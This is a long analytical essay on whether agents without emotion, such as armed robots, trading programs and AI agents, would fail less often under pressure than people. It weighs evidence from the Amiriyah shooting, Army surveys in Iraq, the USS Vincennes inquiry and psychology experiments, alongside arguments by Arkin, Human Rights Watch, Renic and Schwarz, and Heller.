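# Agents Without Emotion: Which Failures They Avoid and Which They Introduce

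## What it means for an agent to lack emotion

An emotionless agent is a decision-maker, usually a machine, that works without fear, anger or other emotions. Armed robots, trading programs and AI systems that act on a user's behalf can all count as examples, depending on how emotion is defined. Fear, anger and panic make people err under pressure (threat, time limits, repeated failure or high stakes), and since at least the 2000s some roboticists and ethicists have argued that machines without these emotions would do less harm. Critics answer that emotion also holds people back from harm, or that removing it only replaces these failures with others. The phrase "without emotion" has at least three senses, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

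### A decision in six seconds

NPR's *Anatomy of a Shooting* (2006) reconstructs a US patrol's encounter with a car at an intersection in Amiriyah, a district of western Baghdad, on 24 June 2005. A sniper had seriously wounded a soldier from the same unit there the day before. When the patrol arrived, the soldiers heard another shot and quickly got out of their vehicles. Iraqi troops working with them had just stopped one car when a second approached at 30 to 40 miles an hour, with a man driving alone. The car was about 100 metres away, so Staff Sergeant Joe Romero had about six seconds to decide whether it carried a bomb.

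The rules called for a warning shot, then a shot to disable the car, then a lethal one. Romero says he and his partner fired at the hood and a tyre, the car kept coming, and he shot at the driver's head from 25 or 30 metres. But Iraqi shopkeepers say the driver was already braking, and two of them say the first shot killed him. The driver was Yasser Salihee, a doctor who worked as a journalist. The soldiers found a press card and a phone in the car. An Army investigator ruled the shooting justified.

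A machine in Romero's place would have no friend in hospital and no life to lose. The brigade's chief law officer told NPR that "Rule number one is to come home alive". That rule would not apply to a robot standing alone in the road, though it would still apply to one guarding soldiers. The machine would still have six seconds, a driver who may or may not be slowing down, and a profile (single man in a white car) that fits bombers and a great many other people. Fear may have made Romero fire too soon, but a perfectly calm person with the same profile in mind might also have fired.

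One shooting is not enough to distinguish between those explanations, but a larger set of cases gives some idea of how much feeling mattered. *Dangerous feelings* (Gregory, 2019) draws on 154 declassified reports on incidents at military checkpoints in which US forces harmed civilians. Investigators found that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 incidents and broken them in five. One victim was holding a potato that soldiers took for a grenade. Gregory argues that rules explain only part of these decisions and that feelings, instincts and intuitions counted for just as much. Inkstick's summary of the research, *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous*, reports that soldiers mentioned bad feelings and gut instincts even when investigators had asked only for the facts.

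The reports cover only encounters that went wrong, so they cannot show how often a bad feeling turned out to be right, or how often it passed and the soldier did not fire. They also give reason to doubt that feeling was the root cause. According to Gregory, the feelings rested on assumptions about race and gender that marked "military-age males" as dangerous before they did anything. A machine could learn the same assumptions from its training data and act on them without fear.

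### Three senses of the phrase

Someone who calls a machine emotionless may mean that it has no felt experience of any kind. They may instead mean that it has no functional emotions, which are internal states that affect behaviour as emotions would, whether or not the machine feels anything. Sometimes people mean only that no emotional human takes part in the decision, as when software replaces a frightened sergeant.

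Psychologists and philosophers have good reasons to distinguish the function of emotions from the feeling of them. *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (Adolphs and Andler, 2018) treats emotions as central states with causal connections to behaviour and other mental states, and sets conscious experience aside. One benefit, the paper claims, is that researchers can then study emotions in animals, which cannot describe what they feel. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies a similar distinction to AI. If intervening on an internal state changes a system's behaviour, that is evidence about the state's causal role, but it does not establish that the system feels anything.

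Suppose that after any attack, a simple robot guard's software raises the threat score of every car for the next 24 hours and shortens the wait before the robot fires. Whether or not it feels afraid, the robot would behave much like an edgy platoon and might kill the same people. An argument that machines cannot feel is therefore no reason to expect them to behave calmly. It does bear on other questions, such as whether the robot can suffer or understand what a death means.

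Without that rule, yesterday's attack leaves no trace in the software. But if the robot only sends an alert and a frightened sergeant decides whether to fire, fear still influences the decision. Removing the sergeant as well eliminates human fear at the moment of firing, but it does not show whether the remaining software lacks emotion. This question now matters in practice for language models, which learn from human writing. Experiments that Zare reviews have found representations of emotion concepts inside these models that influence their behavior. Zare cautions that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a character in a story.

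Arguments for military robots often mix different senses of lacking emotion. In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) expect robots to be unaffected by the "emotions, adrenaline, and stress" that lead soldiers to overreact or commit atrocities. This is a claim about function, and it assumes that the robot has replaced the soldier. They also list fatigue and lack of sleep as human weaknesses, but a machine avoids these because it has no body to tire. A robot outperforming an exhausted soldier therefore does not by itself show that lacking emotion is an advantage.

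### What emotion does in a decision

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early and precise account of why a thinking system might need emotion. *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) responded to the psychologist Ulric Neisser's complaint that computer models of thought had no emotions and lacked the many motives that people act on at once.

Simon starts from a mind that does roughly one thing at a time and works its way down a hierarchy of goals. To reach the 1400 block of a street, it walks one block, crosses the intersection, checks whether it has arrived and, if not, starts again. A new need, such as hunger, goes on a waiting list until the current job ends. This works as long as needs announce themselves well before they become critical. It breaks down when the world sets the deadline. A system that has to survive such deadlines requires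 two further things:

- a process that monitors for urgent conditions more or less continuously while the main job runs;
- the power to set the main job aside when that process detects one, and either resume it later or drop it.

Simon identifies this interrupt mechanism with emotion. It can be triggered by sudden events such as a loud noise, by bodily needs, or by associations in memory, under which he classes anxiety. He treats feelings as a product of the body's arousal and otherwise largely ignores them, so his account is about functional emotion. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) classed it as a "conflict" theory, in which emotions arise when something interrupts a plan or when goals clash.

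In Simon's view, emotion interrupts behaviour more often than it disrupts it. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft rightly drops what he is doing and runs through a practised chain of actions. Disruption occurs when an intense stimulus persists and keeps interrupting the response too, so that the person never completes an organised reaction. This is close to what people ordinarily call panic. Practice usually reduces interruption. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, which an experienced cyclist does not need to do. But Simon also notes that when a response fails and the consequences are painful, the next response may be hastier and worse. A platoon returning to the corner where a sniper hit one of its soldiers fits this description well.

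The second car in Amiriyah arrived while the patrol was busy with the first. A robot that queued its tasks would have dealt with the first car before attending to the second, which would make it unsuitable as a guard. A usable robot guard needs an interrupt, so it must perform part of what Simon took emotion to do. Its designers can still hope to leave out the repeated interruption that wrecks a response. On this view, lacking functional emotion is a matter of which functions are missing and how the rest operate.

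A fair objection is that the account counts too much as emotion. Simon himself mentions a program of the period that learned lists of syllables and stopped learning whenever a new syllable appeared, which few people would call fear. He also allows that "emotion" covers a variety of phenomena and that his theory probably leaves some out, such as the intense emotion of listening to music. An interrupt is better understood as one part of emotion than as the whole of it.

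Other components of emotion also matter for decisions under pressure. Emotions direct attention and shorten the list of actions a person considers. *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity* gives the example of a woman who is so ashamed after an argument that she stops considering her plan for the evening and thinks only of ways to end the feeling, such as having a drink. A shorter list saves time but may leave out the best option. Emotions also help people weigh outcomes quickly, as when the soldier has a bad feeling about a car before listing any reasons. Finally, emotions push people to act or hold them back. Lin and colleagues discuss soldiers who brutalise civilians to avenge dead comrades. In a possible example of restraint, a member of Romero's brigade told NPR that the thought of being involved in one more innocent death was at times unbearable, although the soldier did not say whether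 this ever prevented a shot.

Psychologists have not settled whether emotion helps or hurts on balance. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories*, a review, cites evidence that emotions make people use information less carefully and favour the short term. It also cites evidence that emotions improve decisions, but mostly from cases where a mild good mood helps with problem solving. Those cases are weak evidence about how fear affects the decisions of a man with a rifle.

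### The agents and their supervisors

The debate began with weapons, for which the vocabulary is fairly settled, at least in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A lethal autonomous weapon, with the human "out of the loop", selects and engages targets by itself once activated. With the human "on the loop", an operator monitors the weapon and can halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon, with the human "in the loop", engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the word "groups" makes the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons less clear, because a semi-autonomous weapon may still have to pick out individuals within a group.

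These definitions may change. A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In September, the defense secretary announced a new command for military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

People still decide how to use a weapon that has no human in the loop. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use the weapon. A commander can make those decisions in anger, so human emotion can still influence an attack, but earlier than the moment of firing.

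The directive covers only weapons, but three other kinds of system matter here. A decision-support system ranks, flags or recommends, as when police software marks a person as high-risk, and a human then decides. The design therefore includes a supervisor and that supervisor's emotions. A trading program buys and sells by rule or by statistical model, often too fast for anyone to approve each order. People typically set its limits and can switch it off, which puts them on the loop. A language-model agent uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out with software tools, such as a browser or a code editor. Depending on the set-up, its user may approve every step, check on it occasionally or leave it to run.

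### Names for the errors

Comparing people with machines also takes some vocabulary for mistakes.

- *Automation bias* is the tendency of people to follow a machine's output, or its silence, against other evidence. A guard waves a car through because the scanner shows nothing, although wires are hanging from the boot.
- A *specification error* is a gap between what the makers told or trained an agent to do and what they wanted. A robot with orders to stop every speeding car fires on an ambulance.
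- An *idiosyncratic error* is particular to one agent or occasion, and such errors tend to average out over many decisions. One tired guard misjudges the speed of one car.
- A *systematic error* recurs whenever the same conditions recur. A camera system takes the low sun on a windscreen for a muzzle flash every clear evening.
- *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several agents tend to make on the same cases at the same time. Forty robots with the same software all misread a new model of van on the morning it first appears.

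Errors "average out" in the sense that their overall rate stays steady and predictable. A bomber let through by mistake does not cancel a doctor shot by mistake. Errors can also be systematic without being correlated. A single guard who always reads a raised palm as a threat errs systematically, but the guards on either side may read it correctly.

The checkpoint reports are evidence that people, like machines, can make correlated errors as well as idiosyncratic ones. If soldiers across many units shared the assumption that Gregory describes, their mistakes were partly systematic and partly correlated. Identical software may well strengthen the correlation. How much harm that adds depends on how many copies are running and how closely their errors match.

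### The positions in dispute

Lin and colleagues argue that agents without fear, anger or panic would make fewer harmful mistakes under pressure than people do, though they would still make some. Other writers hold that emotion also prevents harm, through alarm, doubt and pity, so an agent without it would lose these restraints too. A separate reply is that failures would instead come from designers who specify the agent badly, supervisors who trust it too much, and fleets of identical systems that repeat one mistake.

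## The case that agents without emotion behave better under pressure

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes the best-known argument for emotionless weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He gives six reasons to expect that armed robots could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do, and three of them concern pressure. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, even at the risk of being destroyed. Its designers can leave out the anger, frustration and fear that cloud soldiers' judgment. It also need not fall into "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress neglect or distort new information that contradicts what they already believe. His other reasons are better sensors, faster combination of data from many sources, and the restraint that soldiers might show if a robot beside them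 could report abuses.

Arkin is right to treat self-preservation and fear separately, because a machine can have the goal of preserving itself without being afraid. An army that has paid millions for a robot may well program it to shoot before a suspicious car gets close. Conversely, a soldier who fires a gun by remote control keeps all his emotions but has much less need to protect himself.

In the Amiriyah shooting, the goal of self-protection may have mattered more than fear. By Romero's account, the car was going 35 miles an hour and was a little under two seconds away when he fired at the driver. A robot that its owners were willing to lose could have used that time to find out whether the car was braking. It could have done so even if its software included something like fear, as long as its orders to wait took priority.

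Arkin expects robots to be more ethical than human soldiers, not perfectly ethical, and he thinks soldiers have set a low standard. Testing his claim requires comparing how often each goes wrong in similar situations, because one terrible mistake by a robot or one shooting by a frightened sergeant would not settle it. He had no such figures for robots. He called his own laboratory's designs very preliminary and listed "daunting problems", including how to tell combatants from civilians and how to turn the laws of war into something a machine can apply. His designs also included a form of artificial guilt, so he did not want to leave out everything resembling emotion.

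Arkin later narrowed the proposal. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin (2015) recommends autonomous weapons only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in a demilitarised zone. He would use them alongside soldiers in high-intensity wars between states, with a way for humans to override them, and keep them out of counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. He supports a moratorium until researchers know whether the weapons can save civilian lives, and says he would not oppose a ban if it turns out they cannot. His position is much more cautious than the slogan that robots do not panic, and it rules out much of the work that Romero's patrol was doing in Baghdad.

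### Anger in the Army's 2006 survey

Arkin takes much of his evidence about soldiers from a survey that the US Army carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and was the first in its series to ask about ethical conduct. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels. Officials told the Associated Press that they had picked the units with the most exposure to combat, so the 10% is not an estimate for all US troops in Iraq.

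The link with anger supports Arkin less directly than it appears to, because heavy combat could explain part of it. The Army found the same near-doubling among soldiers who had seen heavy combat, and again among those who screened positive for a mental-health problem, and these groups overlap. Heavy combat makes people angry, and it also puts them in Iraqi houses, where they have more opportunities to break doors and shout at frightened families.

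A made-up example shows how much of the result this overlap could explain. Take 100 soldiers who patrol and 100 who mostly stay on base. Suppose that 15% of the patrolling soldiers and 5% of those on base mistreat civilians, and that anger makes no difference to either rate. Suppose also that 80 of the patrolling soldiers are angry, but only 20 of those on base.

| | Angry soldiers | Angry soldiers who mistreat civilians | Calm soldiers | Calm soldiers who mistreat civilians |
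|---|---|---|---|---|
| On patrol | 80 | 12 | 20 | 3 |
| On base | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 13 | 100 | 7 |

The overall rate is 10%, and the rate among angry soldiers is nearly double the rate among calm ones, even though anger has no effect on anyone's behaviour in this example. A robot sent on the same patrols would not be angry, but these figures don't rule out that it would do what the patrolling soldiers did.

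For *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) surveyed a brigade in Iraq. Soldiers who screened positive for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of having mistreated a civilian as the rest did (odds ratio 4.22). After the researchers adjusted for combat exposure, depression, rank, age and several other factors, the odds ratio fell to 1.00, which means no difference in the odds. Combat exposure remained a strong predictor. Only 28 soldiers in that analysis had reported mistreatment, so the estimates are rough, and the researchers did not run the same test on anger.

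The survey also doesn't show whether the anger or the conduct came first, because soldiers reported both at the same time. A soldier may hit a civilian because he is angry, or he may stay angry for months about the patrol on which he did it. Angry soldiers may be more willing to admit what they did. Each soldier also had to judge for himself whether he had acted "when it was not necessary."

Later work gives Arkin somewhat better support. *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War* (Wilk, Bliese and colleagues, 2013) compared how strongly aggression, PTSD and particular combat experiences were associated with unethical conduct, using standardised coefficients to put the associations on a common scale. Aggression had the strongest link, at 0.30, against 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and 0.04 for PTSD. So aggression seems to matter beyond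 the amount of fighting a soldier has seen. But aggression is not quite the same as anger, since many angry people never hit anyone. Kicking a civilian is also itself an aggressive act, so part of the link may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

So I think anger probably played some part in the mistreatment, but we can't tell from the surveys how much less mistreatment there would have been without it. The surveys also come from a counterinsurgency, the kind of war in which Arkin would not use the robots.

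### What ninety minutes of training did

Some of the misconduct may have had causes other than rage. In the 2006 survey, 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite having received ethics training. Arkin's list of explanations for war crimes includes revenge and frustration, but it also includes three problems an army can address without replacing its soldiers: poor training, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count.

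After a 2007 survey showed no improvement, the general in charge of Multi-National Division-Center in Iraq ordered new ethics training for everyone under him. Warner and colleagues describe sessions of 60 to 90 minutes built around clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Leaders at each level taught those directly below them, down to the small groups that served in combat together. For example, after watching a clip of soldiers searching a village following a fight, a group would discuss stress, excessive force and warning signs such as cursing or killing animals.

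The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training and 421 from the same brigade about three months after it. The share who reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share who reported witnessing a comrade's brutality or mistreatment fell from 8.6% to 2.9%. The share who had not known how to respond to an ethical situation fell from 30.0% to 11.2%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. Reports of hitting or kicking also fell, from 6.1% to 3.3%, but chance could plausibly explain a difference of that size.

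The study has real weaknesses. The researchers could not assign soldiers to training at random, had no untrained brigade for comparison, and relied on soldiers' reports of their own conduct. A soldier whose sergeant has led a discussion about why destroying houses is wrong may be less willing to admit having done it. Warner and colleagues think this unlikely to explain the result, because the survey was anonymous and came months after the training. Two other facts support them, because each gave reason to expect conduct to get worse. In the wider 2007 survey, soldiers who had been in Iraq longer reported more unethical behaviour, and the brigade's second sample had seen more combat than the first on several measures.

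If the improvement is even partly real, soldiers can behave better without becoming emotionless, since the trained soldiers were presumably still angry. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) quotes the acting Army surgeon general, Gale Pollock, as saying of the 2006 results that anger is a normal reaction to seeing friends killed, and that good leaders can keep people from acting on it. She went too far in suggesting that the troops had not acted on angry thoughts, since a tenth of them had reported mistreating civilians. Still, the training results suggest that she was right about leaders.

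This also sets a higher standard for Arkin's robots. If soldiers do much less damage after watching some film clips and discussing them with their sergeant, then a robot has to outperform those soldiers. Arkin seems open to such remedies. In 2015 he welcomed other technical approaches, including systems that would give soldiers ethical advice but leave the decision to them.

### The USS *Vincennes*

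Arkin's example of scenario fulfilment is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's Aegis combat system collected radar and other data, displayed it to the crew and recorded it, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew said they had seen.

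Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The crew's accounts differ from the recordings on almost everything that mattered.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Identity signal | Only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | A Mode II signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
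| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet when the captain turned the firing key | Descending, with several of the crew recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 to 450 knots |
| Course | Inside the airway, about three miles from its centre line | Veering towards the American ships |

The crew had very little time. Aegis first detected the airliner about seven minutes before the captain, Will Rogers, turned the key, and Rogers knew of it for only roughly three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. During that time he was also directing a gun battle, one of his guns had fouled, and the ship was heeling over in a hard turn at 30 knots. The recordings show that one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar for guiding the missiles, because the officer who had to authorise it kept pressing the wrong buttons in the wrong order.

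The F-14 label probably came from a mistake that the equipment made easy. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen followed the airliner, but he had to move the zone from which his device picked up identity signals by hand, and it stayed near the airport. A calm person could also have forgotten to move it. Fogarty thought that the device could have received a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator announced a possible F-14, and others repeated it.

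Stress may explain the false reports that the aircraft was descending. They came repeatedly from a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, who was reportedly shouting towards the end. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed them on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help and concluded from their analysis that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". On this account, the coordinator was convinced that he was watching an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit.

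Fogarty also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the ship's computer system. This is about as close as the case comes to supporting Arkin's claim. Aegis had the aircraft's correct altitude and no Mode II signal from it, and a program reading those data directly would not have needed a petty officer's shouted reports.

But the finding about stress is cautious, and the medical experts arrived after the formal hearings had ended. Fogarty allowed for a simpler mistake. The coordinator may have called out the aircraft's range, which really was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his screen. Some of the memories are also suspect. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the plane was falling into the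 sea.

There is a rival explanation that needs no distortion of any kind. Aegis labelled each aircraft with a track number, and the airliner's number changed:

1. The *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474.
2. A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, reported the same aircraft as track 4131 over the data link that the ships shared. The computer on the *Vincennes* recognised the match, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474.
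3. About three minutes later, a British warship on the link used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers then asked about the contact under its old number. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. *The Vicennes incident*, an article based on the unclassified data from Fogarty's inquiry, treats the mix-up as only one possible explanation.

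A detail in Fogarty's timeline fits this account rather well. About two minutes before the *Vincennes* fired its missiles, an operator on the ship called up track 4474 for five seconds. It was flying at 448 knots, almost exactly the speed some of the crew remembered for the airliner.

Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" on the grounds that 4131 never belonged to two aircraft at once. That does not quite answer the objection, which depends only on 4474 having belonged first to one aircraft and then to another. But the mix-up may not explain everything. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, pointed out that the coordinator's own console would have shown the airliner climbing. I don't think the evidence settles the matter. If the track number does explain the error, whoever answered Rogers gave him accurate data about the wrong aircraft, and removing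 that person's fear would not have prevented it.

It is also unclear whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have decided the matter. In his view, Rogers faced an unidentified aircraft that had come from a partly military airfield, was flying straight at him and was not answering warnings. Under American guidance in the Gulf, ships were to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", an instruction Crist moved to correct. A fearless program with the same guidance would have started with the same suspicion. Crowe also stressed that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Highly automated air defences can make this kind of mistake, as US Patriot missile batteries did when they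 shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

The captain of the *Sides*, David Carlson, was watching the same airliner. He saw it climbing, noticed no emissions typical of an F-14, and judged it to be civilian. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information. Carlson presumably had the usual human emotions, but he was not running a gun battle, and pressure can impair decisions in ways other than causing fear. *Battlefield ethics training*, a study of ethics exercises in the field, cites research in which a heavy mental load interfered with some moral judgments and lack of sleep made people worse at noticing moral issues. Rogers might have benefited as much from having fewer tasks as from being calmer.

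### Experiments on police officers

An experiment, unlike a survey or an inquiry, can vary the threat while keeping the rest of the situation the same. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) did this with 36 police officers. Suspects appeared suddenly on a video screen. Some fired a gun, and the officer was supposed to shoot them. Others had no gun and surrendered. Each officer did the test both with a small cannon that could fire plastic bullets back at them and with the cannon switched off.

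With the cannon on, the officers were more anxious and more inclined to shoot, so they shot more of the people who were surrendering. Their aim also got worse. The same officers took both tests, so differences in character or experience between officers cannot explain the change. The experiment is much better evidence of causation than the Army's survey, even though a plastic bullet is a milder threat than a real one.

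Anxiety did not noticeably change where the officers looked. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected a threatening person to do and less on what they could see. This complicates Arkin's argument, because the officers apparently already had those expectations. A machine without anxiety would avoid that added reliance, but it could still act on expectations like the assumptions behind the checkpoint shootings.

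An officer can improve by getting better at telling a gun from an empty hand, or by demanding more evidence before firing. Demanding more evidence spares more innocent people but can also mean responding too late to someone who is armed. Anxiety pushed the officers towards firing on less evidence, though it also made them respond faster to suspects with guns. A slow response could get a human officer killed, whereas an expendable robot could take the risk of waiting, unless it were protecting someone else.

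### Traders and investors

People have long blamed fear and greed for bad trading decisions, and researchers can measure the results in money. In *Fear and Greed in Financial Markets*, Lo, Repin and Steenbarger (2005) followed 80 day traders through a five-week online training programme. The traders filled in daily surveys of their emotional state and reported their profits and losses. Those who reacted more intensely to gains and losses performed significantly worse. Personality tests did not identify a particular type of person who traded well.

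Strong feelings may have spoiled the trading, but a trader who is bad at the job, or who takes positions too large for his savings, also has more to be upset about. The study cannot fully separate these explanations because the researchers observed the traders' emotions without altering them. It does suggest that excitement over gains goes with poor results just as distress over losses does, which is a reason not to blame fear alone.

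*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) reports a more direct comparison between 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, seven patients with damage elsewhere, and 19 healthy people. Each participant received $20 and played 20 rounds of a game. In each round they could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won and nothing if they lost.

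A bet was worth $1.25 on average (half of $2.50), so betting every time maximised expected winnings. A person who did so would finish with $25 on average, against $20 for someone who never bet, and would have only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

| | Rounds in which they bet | Bets immediately after a losing round | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with damage to emotion-related areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 |
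| Healthy participants | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 |
| Patients with damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 |

The middle column matters most. After losing a dollar, the healthy participants bet only about two times in five, although a loss did not make the next bet any worse. The patients with emotional impairments kept betting as before. The patients with other brain damage behaved much like the healthy group, so brain damage in general does not explain the difference. This last group's low final sum looks like bad luck, since they bet slightly more often than the healthy participants.

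These patients are close to a human version of an emotionless agent, and they did better than the healthy participants. But the researchers had designed a game in which betting was always the right choice. If the prize were $1.50 instead of $2.50, a bet would be worth only 75 cents. If everyone kept betting at the same rates, the patients, undeterred by losses, would lose about $4.20 on average over 20 rounds, and the healthy participants about $2.90. Caution after a loss is a mistake when the odds are known to be good, but real investors almost never know the odds, so a loss gives them some evidence about what the odds are.

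The group was also small, and the patients had lost only some emotional functions. An ordinary trading program doesn't resemble them very closely either. Its designer may well have programmed it to sell after a fall in price, for reasons unrelated to fear, and it will then sell every time the price falls.

### How much of the error is emotional

Together, the two experiments are good evidence that emotion causes some failures under pressure. Threat made police officers shoot surrendering people more often, and investors with normal emotional responses passed up good bets after a loss. The surveys from Iraq and the record of the *Vincennes* are consistent with this, but they don't rule out other causes as well as the experiments do.

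Arkin's claim is about total performance, so he also has to show that robots would add fewer errors than they remove. Suppose that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fire on ten cars in every 10,000, and that fear accounts for four of those. A robot that lacked fear and otherwise matched the soldiers would wrongly fire on six. If it also fired on five cars that any soldier would have recognised as harmless, the total would be eleven, one more than for the soldiers. The experiments with the officers and investors provide some evidence about the errors that fear causes, but all the participants were human, so the results provide no evidence about the errors that a robot would add.

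## The case that emotion prevents failures

Arkin's total must also include the mistakes that emotion prevents. Suppose pity or doubt stops the soldiers at the same imaginary checkpoint from wrongly firing on seven more cars in every 10,000. A robot without fear, pity or doubt would avoid the four mistakes that fear causes but make these seven, so it would wrongly fire on thirteen cars, compared with the soldiers' ten.

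Nobody has real figures of this kind. People who defend emotion make at least three different claims: that compassion restrains killing, that fear and unease warn of danger before a person can give reasons, and that people can refuse orders that machines would carry out. Psychologists have tested the claim about warning in experiments, but the evidence for the other two comes mostly from historical cases that writers picked to make a point. Some critics of autonomous weapons also object on moral principle to ever letting a machine decide to kill a person, an objection that no error rate could refute.

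### Compassion and cold violence

*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would feel no compassion. It accepted that robots would be less likely to harm civilians out of fear or anger. But it argued that empathy makes people more reluctant to harm others, and that robots would lack this reluctance too.

In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), the organisation extends the argument to policing. UN principles require police officers to exercise restraint, and compassion can help them use no more force than the threat requires. The organisation also expects armed robots to misread people. Someone facing a robot may not know how to behave and may look frightened, and the robot could mistake that fear for a threat. A police officer might recognise the fear and talk the person down.

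A machine might conceivably learn to recognise fear without feeling anything, although Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that a machine would ever do it as well as a person. Compassion, by contrast, gives an officer who has understood the situation a motive to hold fire. Human Rights Watch quotes scholars, UN experts and the Red Cross to show that people have this motive, but their statements cannot establish how often it stops people from shooting.

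Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, attack Arkin's case from another side. Arkin worries about soldiers who kill in anger or panic, but some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the country in drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders counted bodies, which gave soldiers a reason to treat anyone in loose black clothes as an enemy. To explain how ordinary people take part in such things, Renic and Schwarz use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described:

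- *Authorisation*: someone in authority orders or approves the violence, so subordinates no longer see it as their own choice.
- *Routinisation*: the organisation divides killing into technical tasks, which leaves few moments when anyone would stop to ask whether it is right.
- *Dehumanisation*: people come to see the victims as a category, to which the usual moral rules don't seem to apply.

Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three. Operators would defer to the computer, the work would be spread among programmers, commanders and technicians, and the software would represent a person as a pattern in data. They see the beginnings of this in the American drone campaign, where one intelligence source said analysts called a man they were following a "selector" and stopped using his name.

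These examples refute the idea that removing rage would remove atrocity. They are weaker evidence that compassion would have prevented it, because everyone involved had ordinary human emotions and the killing still went ahead. Renic and Schwarz can reply that the system first had to wear down people's compassion, and that a robot has none. But they also picked cases in which organisation made killing worse. As they acknowledge, the laws of war are a system too, and those laws exist because soldiers' own judgment was not enough.

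### Heller's reply

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who does not exist. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he describes this soldier as someone who sees accurately, keeps anger and fear out of his decisions and reliably does what he has decided. Real soldiers are tired, overloaded and scared. Researchers found that simulated combat impaired the thinking of experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than getting drunk would have.

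Heller also argues that compassion cannot prevent most of the civilian deaths that soldiers cause. A soldier who mistakes a farmer for an insurgent will not spare him out of compassion for civilians. Heller cites one estimate that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq came from misidentification, and another that 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan did.

This is a good objection to relying only on compassion for civilians. But a soldier who is reluctant to kill anyone, even an enemy, will sometimes hesitate over a man he has mistaken for an insurgent, and the man may live. The 70% figure might therefore have been higher without compassion, though we can't tell from the estimates by how much.

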